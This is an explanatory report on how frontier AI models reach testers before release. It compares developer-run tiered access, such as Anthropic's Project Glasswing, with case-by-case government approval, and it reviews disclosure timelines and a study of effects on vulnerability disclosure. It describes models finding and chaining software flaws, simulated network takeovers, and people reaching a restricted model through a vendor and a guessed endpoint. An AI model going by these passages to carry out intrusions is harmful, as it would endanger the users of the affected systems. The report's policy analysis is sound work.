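# Tiered pre-release access for vetted testers of frontier AI models compared with case-by-case government approval

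## Who tests a frontier model before launch, and who decides on its release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually let some outsiders try a new model before the public can. These include government laboratories, research groups, and companies that want to check their own products against it. For years, developers mostly arranged this access privately with the testers. In 2026, models became able to find and exploit software flaws largely on their own, and who gets a new model first became a national security question.

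In 2026 the United States tried both of the two broad ways to handle the testing and release of frontier models. Under tiered access, a model comes out in steps. Vetted testers, meaning companies, institutions or people who have been checked and admitted, get the model earlier than the public or get a less restricted version of it. Under case-by-case approval, a government decides separately on each model before its release.

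### Why the same model helps defenders and attackers

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Finding one means reading code, looking for a situation the programmer did not foresee (such as a message longer than the space reserved for it), and checking whether the program then misbehaves. This work is the same whether the goal is to repair the program or to break into the computers that run it. Afterwards, a defender writes a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability, while an attacker writes an exploit, a working method or program that uses it. Defenders often write exploits too, to prove that a flaw is real. A developer therefore cannot simply remove the harmful part of the skill from a model and release the rest.

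Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. In *Policy and Disclosure* (2026), team member Natalie Silvanovich reports that it now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises an article by Melissa Hathaway, who blames decades of rushed software for the backlog of vulnerabilities that models are now finding.

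Repair is slower. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers, who had patched 629 of them, about one in eight, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the reports were only days old and some may be false alarms, so the share that maintainers eventually fix should be higher. But the dashboard counts patches that exist, and many users may not have installed them.

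An attacker needs only one machine where a flaw hasn't been fixed, so defenders have to get it fixed on every machine that matters. If both receive a new model at the same time, the attacker probably benefits more in the first few weeks. This is the case for giving defenders a head start, a period when they have a new model and attackers do not.

A head start has limits. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have closed much of the gap on tests of hacking skill. It also warns that a fixation on the newest models may distract from dull measures such as proper authentication and resistance to phishing.

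### The life of one vulnerability

How long a head start needs to be depends on how long a repair takes. Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system on most servers), is a good example because its dates are public. A 2017 change meant to optimise the kernel's cryptographic code had an unnoticed side effect that let an ordinary user alter the copies of trusted programs held in memory, and so take full control of the machine.

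The flaw had been in the Linux kernel for about nine years. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), a security notice to the university's staff, the Linux security team received a report of the flaw on 23 March 2026. Developers committed a patch on 1 April. The flaw received a CVE number, its identifier in the international list of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, on 22 April, and the details became public on 29 April. Someone posted a working exploit within 24 hours, and reports of real attacks had appeared by 30 April. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added Copy Fail to its list of actively exploited flaws on 1 May, according to Tom's Hardware's *CISA flags actively exploited ‘Copy Fail’ Linux kernel flaw*.

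Nine days from report to patch is quick, but getting the patch to users took longer. Few people install the kernel directly. Most use a distribution, a packaged version of Linux from a company or a volunteer project, and each distributor has to adopt the patch and pass it on. TechNadu noted in *CISA Warns of Severe CopyFail Linux Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation (CVE-2026-31431)* that the patch had still not fully reached many distributions when CISA gave civilian federal agencies until 15 May to update.

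In security, the patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, adds an "upstream" gap, in which the original author has a fix but the firms that ship the product have not yet included it. Willis argues that for end users, a flaw is fixed only once the update is on their device.

### The 90-day custom and its end

Anyone who finds a flaw has to decide when to publish it. Publishing immediately helps attackers exploit it, but if the finder says nothing, a negligent vendor can leave it unfixed for years. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, sets a deadline, and publishes when the deadline passes. Project Zero popularised a 90-day deadline.

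Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, in force from 2021 to November 2026, a vendor had 90 days to patch a flaw. If it did, Project Zero waited another 30 days after the patch before publishing the details, so that users could install it. A patch on day 47, for example, meant publication on day 77. If there was no patch, Project Zero published the details on day 90, apart from a short grace period. If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had seven days instead of 90. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can already use while its vendor does not know of it or has no patch for it.

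All of this assumed that a flaw would stay secret for a few months. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security researcher Himanshu Anand's view that the custom rests on outdated assumptions, starting with the idea that whoever finds a bug is probably the only person to have spotted it. In November 2026, two of the organisations that find the most flaws acted on much the same view. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a patch exists, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Three days after Project Zero announced this, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that a bug one model can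 find is increasingly likely to be found by another model too.

Silvanovich considers the old 30-day pause between a patch and the release of technical details pointless, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out the flaw almost immediately. In her view, the pause only creates a false sense of secrecy. But Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 30-day pause before full technical details appear, to give users time to update.

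Copy Fail offers a little support for the pause. The patch was public for four weeks before the details came out, and the attacks mentioned in UCLA's notice became known only afterward. But this is one flaw, and attacks during those four weeks might have gone unnoticed. Project Zero's change also isn't stricter in every case. Under the 90-day version, a flaw patched on day 47 stays private until day 90, 13 days longer than before.

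Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden cut to the deadline would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while companies were still speeding up their repairs, so the deadline comes down in stages. Anthropic likewise allows more time for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure.

Early access to a model is a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Defenders get the model privately before everyone else does. If the private period ends before people have installed the patches, it loses much of its value.

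### Early users, the people who pick them, and the decision to launch

News coverage in 2026 often conflated three questions: who may use a model early, who chooses those users, and who decides whether to release it to the public. Each question can have a different answer. For example, a government agency can test a model for weeks without having any say over its launch, and a ministry can block a release even when the developer chose every tester.

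RUSI distinguishes early users by what they want from a model: governments want to see what it can do, independent evaluators check its safety and security, and defenders use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. External auditors may soon join the evaluators. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

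RUSI's complaint about how users are chosen is less about tiers than about accountability: who sets the tiers, whether the criteria are public, and what an organisation can do if it doesn't qualify. Developers have been setting their own tiers for some time. In 2019, when the fear was disinformation rather than hacking, OpenAI released versions of its text generator GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners, so that people could study the effects of each stage before the next.

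In the United States, the developer has normally decided whether to launch a model. The table lists the main alternatives, with the closest American case for each.

| Design | What is decided | Who decides | How often | Nearest US case by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer picks testers | Which organisations get the model first | The developer | For each model, with later additions | Anthropic's Project Glasswing |
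| Developer verifies many users | Whether an applicant may use a less restricted version | The developer, by its own criteria | For each applicant | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber |
| Developer and government pick testers together | Which trusted partners get the model early | Both, by agreement | For each model above a threshold | Executive Order 14409 |
| Government approves each customer | Whether a particular organisation may use the model | The government | For each customer of each model | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
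| Government approves each release | Whether the model may go to the public | The government | For each model | No standing scheme; a June 2026 directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launch |
| Licence required by law | Whether a developer or model meets conditions in a statute | An authority that the statute names | For each licence, plus any renewals | None |

The column on frequency matters because approving customers can take far more decisions than approving releases. If developers release ten models in a year and each model has 200 prospective customers, approving releases takes ten decisions and approving customers takes 2,000. Each release decision has higher stakes, though, because a mistake affects every user at once.

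Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, combines the designs. It provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days and for early access by jointly chosen "trusted partners", the order's term for outside organisations that get the model before general release. Participation is voluntary. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), expressly rules out reading these provisions as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance.

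### The government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it and shifted its focus to standards and national security.

CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and CAISI later renegotiated both. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers.

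By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public had never seen. Developers frequently give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't learn from a model that refuses to write an exploit what it could do for someone who got around its refusals. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

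CAISI cannot block a release under these agreements. The Next Web describes them as voluntary commitments without a basis in statute, so a developer can withdraw at any time, or find something alarming in its own model and release the model without showing it to anyone. Developers have a motive to stay, however, because a visible refusal would invite legislation. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, adds that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing whether a test affected a launch.

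The office's position has since become less settled. By November 2026, it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

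Another tester, the National Security Agency (NSA), is the American intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. It therefore has a professional interest in both exploiting and fixing vulnerabilities. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director determines which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models" and fall under the order's scheme. The benchmarking behind that decision is classified, which makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to the test. RUSI objects that this secrecy also prevents anyone outside from seeing the criteria.

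Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, cannot license or block a model. Its influence comes from testing models and publishing the results. In spring 2026 it tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and it later did the same for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, called the Mythos test the first government assessment of its kind.

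## Project Glasswing: a developer chooses the first testers

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access to the model so they could search for vulnerabilities in their own software and in open-source code. No law required Anthropic to hold the model back, and the company chose the members itself.

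### What Mythos Preview could do

According to Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a video tool used in many other programs, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

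Anthropic had an interest in making its product sound powerful, so the British government's tests are better evidence. One set was capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

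The institute also ran a longer test, The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

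The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control equipment, though it got stuck on the ordinary computers and never really reached that equipment.

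These results soon went out of date. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026). In June its successor, Mythos 5, again improved modestly on the cyber benchmarks, according to the research group Epoch AI. The institute had estimated in February that models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that pace, The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026).

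Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Their main argument, according to Epoch AI, is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch caused no catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe isn't very strong evidence, since successful intrusions can stay hidden for months. But if a rival model was as capable, or nearly as capable, Glasswing gave its members a shorter head start than the announcement implied.

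### The terms of membership

Anthropic named twelve launch partners, including itself. Of the other eleven, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services make operating systems or run cloud services, Nvidia and Broadcom design chips, and Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sell networking or security products. The remaining two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

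Members could use the model for defensive work, which Anthropic expected to include looking for flaws in their own code, testing finished programs without seeing the source code, securing the laptops and servers on their networks, and carrying out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on one's own systems. Penetration tests are technically offensive work and count as defensive only because the owner has agreed to them, which the model cannot easily check.

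Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits so that the cost would not discourage members from scanning widely. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) that they sent to the model and $125 per million that it wrote. The company also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The cash mattered because the volunteers who maintain much open-source software would have to deal with the extra bug reports.

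Members had to share information and good practice with each other only "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic was to publish what it had learned within 90 days. It published its first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 22 May. By then the members and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but the company withheld most details because users did not yet have the patches.

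Members also had confidentiality terms, which became a problem because a flaw found by JPMorganChase, for example, could affect hundreds of other banks using the same product. Anthropic explained that partners had asked for this protection, partly because they feared that attackers would target them, according to *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026). In May the company told partners that they could generally disclose their membership and share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. Permitted recipients included other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, subject to the usual norms of responsible disclosure.

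The change allowed sharing but did not require it. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* quotes a broader objection from Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI: "No entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

The April announcement mentioned no security conditions for members. When Anthropic expanded the project in June, it said that each new member must meet its security requirements before getting access, but did not list them. Detailed conditions appeared in October, when the company announced that Glasswing members would move into the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the model's safeguards for approved security work.

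Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) limits that tier, Specialized Access, to 25 users per organisation. An applicant must attest that it does background checks, uses phishing-resistant logins, controls the devices its staff work on, restricts outgoing network traffic, and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. By default, it also keeps data on how members use the model to look for misuse.

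### Outsiders on the first day

A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) broke the story two weeks later, on 21 April. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), which describes the forum as a channel on the chat service Discord for people who hunt for information about unreleased models.

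One member of the group worked for a contractor of Anthropic's and already had some access through that job. The group then guessed the model's web address from the naming pattern Anthropic had used for earlier models. According to Fortune (2026), they knew the pattern from data that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training startup. Fortune reported on 23 April that the group still had access and had used the model continuously, but not for cyberattacks.

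Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the intrusion had reached its core systems or spread beyond the vendor. It does not appear to have published the outcome or said what it changed as a result.

The security conditions of June and October cover some of the same weaknesses, such as unchecked staff and long-lived keys, but Anthropic has not presented them as a response to the leak. They also apply to customers. The April intruders came in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so even perfect rules for members might not have stopped them. More people can always reach a restricted model than the membership list shows, because staff and contractors at the developer, and at any cloud company that hosts the model, can reach it too.

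The group said it acted out of curiosity, and it gave Bloomberg a demonstration. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service could have used the same route and would have kept it secret.

### The White House objects to 70 more members

In late April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120, but the White House told the company it opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and Bloomberg confirmed it through an anonymous official, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

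The administration had two reasons. It worried that giving more organisations access would make misuse more likely, and the Discord episode had just made that concern more concrete. It also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's use of the model. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was among the officials who thought the company had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive.

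Anthropic disputed the second reason. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The spokesperson added that the company was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more members.

Here the government was acting as a customer as much as a regulator. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had revealed on 19 April that the National Security Agency was already using Mythos, although Anthropic had not named it as a member. Officials would oppose new members whether they wanted to limit misuse or get the NSA faster service, and it is hard to tell from outside which concern weighed more.

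The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Yet in May, Babu reported, the Pentagon was deploying Mythos to find and patch flaws across the government while hurrying to stop depending on the company.

On 2 June, less than five weeks after the White House's objection became public, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, more than twice the number in the plan that the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the expansion to several weeks of close work with existing members, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, but does not explain how the company resolved the objection. The administration may have wanted a say in choosing members more than a fixed limit on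 their number, but the public record doesn't show whether this was so.

The newcomers came from more than 15 countries. Many worked in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, fields that the first group had barely covered. Anthropic said it had looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

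That brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic declined to name the new members, but CPO Magazine lists several that confirmed their membership, including Samsung, the login company Okta, NATO and South Korea's internet security agency.

### Complaints from those left out

Starting with very large companies made sense because Microsoft or Apple can fix a flaw once and send the repair to a billion devices. A thousand small firms with the same model could only have reported the flaw and waited for a fix.

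Still, the selection was easy to criticise. All eleven outside launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Anthropic described the other 40 or so organisations only in general terms and published no procedure for organisations to apply or appeal, although it invited open-source maintainers to apply through a separate programme. RUSI's complaint that outsiders cannot see who sets the tiers, or by what criteria, applies almost exactly to the first Glasswing list.

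Smaller companies and independent researchers had the weakest position. Brett J. Goldstein argued in The New York Times that Mythos put individuals and smaller teams at a "cybersecurity disadvantage". JPMorganChase was the only bank named as a partner at launch. Several other large American banks began testing the model soon afterwards, but American Banker pointed out that community and regional banks depended on what the project's members chose to share.

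European banks without access had even less information, and the French developer Mistral AI began building its own model in response to their exclusion. But Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access.

The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* reports that allied governments in Europe also pressed for access and EU institutions openly demanded it, while only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate the model at first. Britain had access through its AI Security Institute, and its intelligence agencies could use the model through the institute too. On 1 June, nearly two months after the American companies got access, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was to be the first EU body to receive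 the model.

The June expansion brought in organisations from France, Germany, Italy, India, Japan and South Korea, among others, according to a Financial Times report that Capital Brief summarises. At a conference in Singapore in April, a member of a Chinese think tank reportedly asked for access, and Anthropic declined. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the request and denied that the Chinese government was involved.

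Anthropic did not really dispute that too few defenders had the model. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. But it argued that no developer, itself included, had yet built safeguards strong enough to stop misuse of such a model after a general release. In the meantime it offered outsiders substitutes, including a code-scanning product that ran on its public models and, for trusted security teams that asked, the tools it had built for Glasswing members.

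In August, Anthropic opened the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 to more defenders through security companies' products and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Independent researchers had to wait six months for access. From October, those with a paid account and government identification could apply for the lowest tier of the Cyber Verification Program, which includes the newer Mythos models with more of their safeguards in place. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

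### What each extra tester adds

A new member helps most when its software is widely used. The first 50 organisations included makers of operating systems, browsers, cloud services and network equipment, so their repairs protected many people outside the project. Later members tend to reach fewer people each, but they bring in software that other members are unlikely to examine, such as a water company's control system. Those systems stay exposed while their owners are left out.

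Each new member also raises the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that every organisation has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in over some period, independently of the rest. With 50 members, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. With 120, the number the White House opposed, it is 70%, and with 200 it is 87%. Nobody knows the true figure for each member, and it must vary a lot between a large bank and a small software project. The number of people may matter more than the number of organisations. If 200 members each filled their 25 places, 5,000 people would have access.

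An outsider might gain access to the model or steal information about the flaws it has found. The model stays on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners run, so the company can cut off an intruder once it notices one. Stolen findings are harder to deal with, because a thief could exploit each flaw until users had installed the patch. By late May most members had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, so even one member's list would be useful to a thief. Looser confidentiality terms help other defenders protect themselves, but they also increase the risk of theft because more people hold the lists.

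The case for wider access grows stronger with time. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. As that time approaches, a leak would give attackers less of a head start, and defenders without access have less time to prepare. This favours starting with a small group and then widening access quickly, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

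Anthropic can't hand-pick the hundreds of thousands of members it had in mind. With 100,000 members, a leak would be almost certain even if each had only a one in 10,000 chance of causing one. At that size, security has to come mainly from safeguards in the model that refuse or redirect dangerous requests, whoever makes them. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it had not yet developed good enough safeguards. A week later it released Fable 5, a public model with the abilities of Mythos and new safeguards.

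## What early access did to software security

Project Glasswing's members could search their own software with a model that outsiders lacked, so the project is a test of whether early access improves security. Raw counts of vulnerabilities aren't enough to judge this, because nearly everyone was finding more of them in 2026. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, reports in its review *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the year's total had reached 93,450 CVEs by 9 November.

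*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares firms that had early access to Mythos with firms that did not. Its data cover 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. All are CVEs except 720 that appear only in China's national database. The monthly average rose from about 3,800 CVEs up to March 2026 to about 10,500 from April. Only about one in six of the CVEs published from April affected a firm in the paper's Glasswing group, so early access to Mythos cannot explain most of the worldwide rise.

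### How the study works

The 13 firms in the Glasswing group are the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk assigns each flaw to the firm whose product contains it, regardless of who found it.

Mosk's main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from all its models throughout the period. A second group has 26 large firms, such as Oracle, Intel and Fortinet, from other countries. Some may have received Mythos when Anthropic expanded the project in June, so he includes them only up to May.

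The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose a firm with access to the model published 30 flaws per month before the launch and 90 afterwards, while a firm without access went from 10 to 15. The first firm's output tripled, but whatever raised the second firm's output by half probably affected the first firm too. Dividing 3 by 1.5 leaves a doubling that access might explain.

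Mosk does this for all the firms at once with a regression:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

Here N is the number of flaws in a firm's products published in a month, and "access" is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft having far more code than a router maker. The month effect accounts for anything that affected all firms in the same month. β is then the extra growth in published flaws at firms with access. The method assumes that without Mythos, the number would have grown at the same proportional rate at firms with and without access, which nobody can check directly.

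### More flaws, including serious ones

Mosk estimates β at 0.784 for October 2025 to September 2026, which means that access raised disclosures by roughly 120%, or 36 flaws per firm each month on top of the usual 29. The estimate is imprecise because the Glasswing group has only 13 firms, and the 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about 40% to about 240%.

Many of the extra flaws were serious. Disclosures of flaws that could do more damage than the median flaw rose by about 150%, and disclosures of flaws that an attacker could use over the internet without a password roughly doubled. Disclosures of weaknesses that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as disclosures of flaws that automatic tests catch easily.

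The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not rise. This suggests that members did not inflate the figures by publishing old flaws they had kept back. Published flaws found by members' own teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32.

But those internal finds make up only about a third of the increase. Reports from outsiders, who did not have Mythos, also tripled, and most of that growth came from people with no credited find in 2024. Some of them were probably using public AI models on well-known products. If they focused more on Microsoft or Google than on Chinese router makers, part of the 120% has little to do with early access.

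### Whether Chinese firms are a fair comparison

The Chinese firms differ from the members in more than access. They are smaller, and even the 27 that Mosk identified by name average only five published flaws a month. Five firms, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the group's flaws. Chinese law also requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what anyone may tell organisations abroad.

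If the Chinese government had tightened these rules after the Mythos announcement, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the members' growth would have looked more impressive than it was. Mosk looked for signs of this and found none. Chinese disclosures rose from 157 a month to 193, and organisations independent of the vendors issued about the same share of them as before. He cannot rule out that the authorities kept some flaws out of every public database.

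VulDB, an independent organisation that issues many of the CVE numbers for Chinese products, issued 172 in April but only 18 in July, before the count recovered in August. This unusual dip probably makes the measured effect somewhat too large for the summer months.

A bigger problem is that Chinese firms also lacked access to Anthropic's ordinary models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which the public could use from February. When Mosk allows for a separate effect from Opus 4.6, his estimate of Mythos's effect falls from 120% to about 63%.

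The rise is only about 40% when measured against the 26 large non-Chinese firms. It meets the usual standard of statistical significance on one test and falls just short on another. Timing may explain much of the gap, since this comparison stops in May, before the largest increases. The estimates against Chinese firms were also modest in the first two months of access, at roughly 27% and 68%.

Some of the 26 may also have had Mythos already, because Anthropic did not name every organisation that received it in April. Oracle may be one of them. Anthropic's May progress report said Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and Mosk's figures for the company rise from 28 flaws a month before the launch to 67 in April and May and 719 from June to September. Counting a firm that had the model as one that did not would make the effect look too small.

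The estimate passes several other checks. There is no effect when the launch is assumed to have happened a year earlier, and leaving out any single member gives a rise of between 100% and 140%. Disclosures are still about twice as high after allowing for members' own long-term trend. Early access very probably led members to publish more flaws, but 120% looks like the upper part of the plausible range, and 40% to 60% is just as defensible.

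### Repair times and outside researchers

Finding more flaws could have overwhelmed the people who fix them. Mosk checked this using 658 reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to vendors and records the dates. Members did not take longer to fix these flaws after they got Mythos. If anything they were faster, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% relative to other vendors. Linux distributions also kept up, with a median delay of one day both before and after.

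But these figures cover only flaws that someone has fixed and disclosed. A member that finds 500 flaws and publishes 50 with their fixes looks as quick as one that found only those 50. Members had found thousands of serious flaws by late May, but Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. The companies may therefore have long queues of flaws awaiting a fix or disclosure, which outsiders can't measure.

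Early access also affected independent researchers. Many earn money from bug bounties, which vendors pay for reports of flaws, and the vendors' own teams were now searching the same code with a better tool. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who had at least one credited find in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on members' code stayed in the field but reported about 57% fewer flaws in that code, relative to researchers who had not worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms.

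If this result holds, early access also helped some firms that were left out, because displaced researchers turned to their software. But the result is less certain than the firm-level one. The confidence interval for the 57% drop runs from about 7% to 80%, and part of the decline seems to continue a drift that began in 2025. The drop is also small in absolute terms, at about one fewer find in members' code every two years for each of the 981 researchers who had done most of their work there.

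### Whether attackers lost anything

The study's most striking result is a drop in attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of flaws in members' software within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The table gives Mosk's estimates for different time windows and both comparison groups, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from his standard errors. Zero-days here are flaws with evidence of attacks on or before the day of publication.

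| Share of members' flaws that attackers exploited | Before launch | Change relative to Chinese firms (points) | Change relative to large non-Chinese firms (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one month | 1.4–1.6% | −0.9 (−1.8 to −0.1) | −0.6 (−1.7 to +0.4) |
| Within three months | 1.7–1.9% | −0.8 (−1.8 to +0.3) | −1.2 (−2.2 to −0.3) |
| As zero-days | 1.2–1.4% | −0.8 (−1.6 to −0.1) | −0.9 (−1.6 to −0.1) |

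All six estimates show a decline, but two of the intervals include zero and others nearly do. Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established. The Chinese comparison rests on especially few cases, because only eight Chinese flaws in the window were exploited within three months, compared with 59 at the members. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also tends to surface late, a median of 175 days after publication.

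Even if the share of published flaws exploited within a month really fell, attackers may have exploited just as many flaws as before. If they exploit 14 of 1,000 published flaws within a month, the share is 1.4%. If the firms then publish 2,200 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls by 55%, to 0.6%.

The members' total disclosures grew even more, from 29 flaws per firm each month to about 116, mostly because of Microsoft and Google. If the number of exploited flaws stayed the same, this fourfold rise would cut the exploited share by 75%, more than the two thirds that Mosk measured. In the comparison with large non-Chinese firms, which stops in May, disclosures had risen by about two thirds. That alone would cut the share by 40%, and the rest of the measured fall is within the margin of error.

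The number of exploited flaws stayed about the same. Both before and after the launch, members published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers were already exploiting or went on to exploit within three months, so Mosk attributes the lower share to dilution. But these cases are too few to rule out a large change. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the confidence interval runs from a 68% fall to a 38% rise, and for flaws exploited within one month it includes a doubling.

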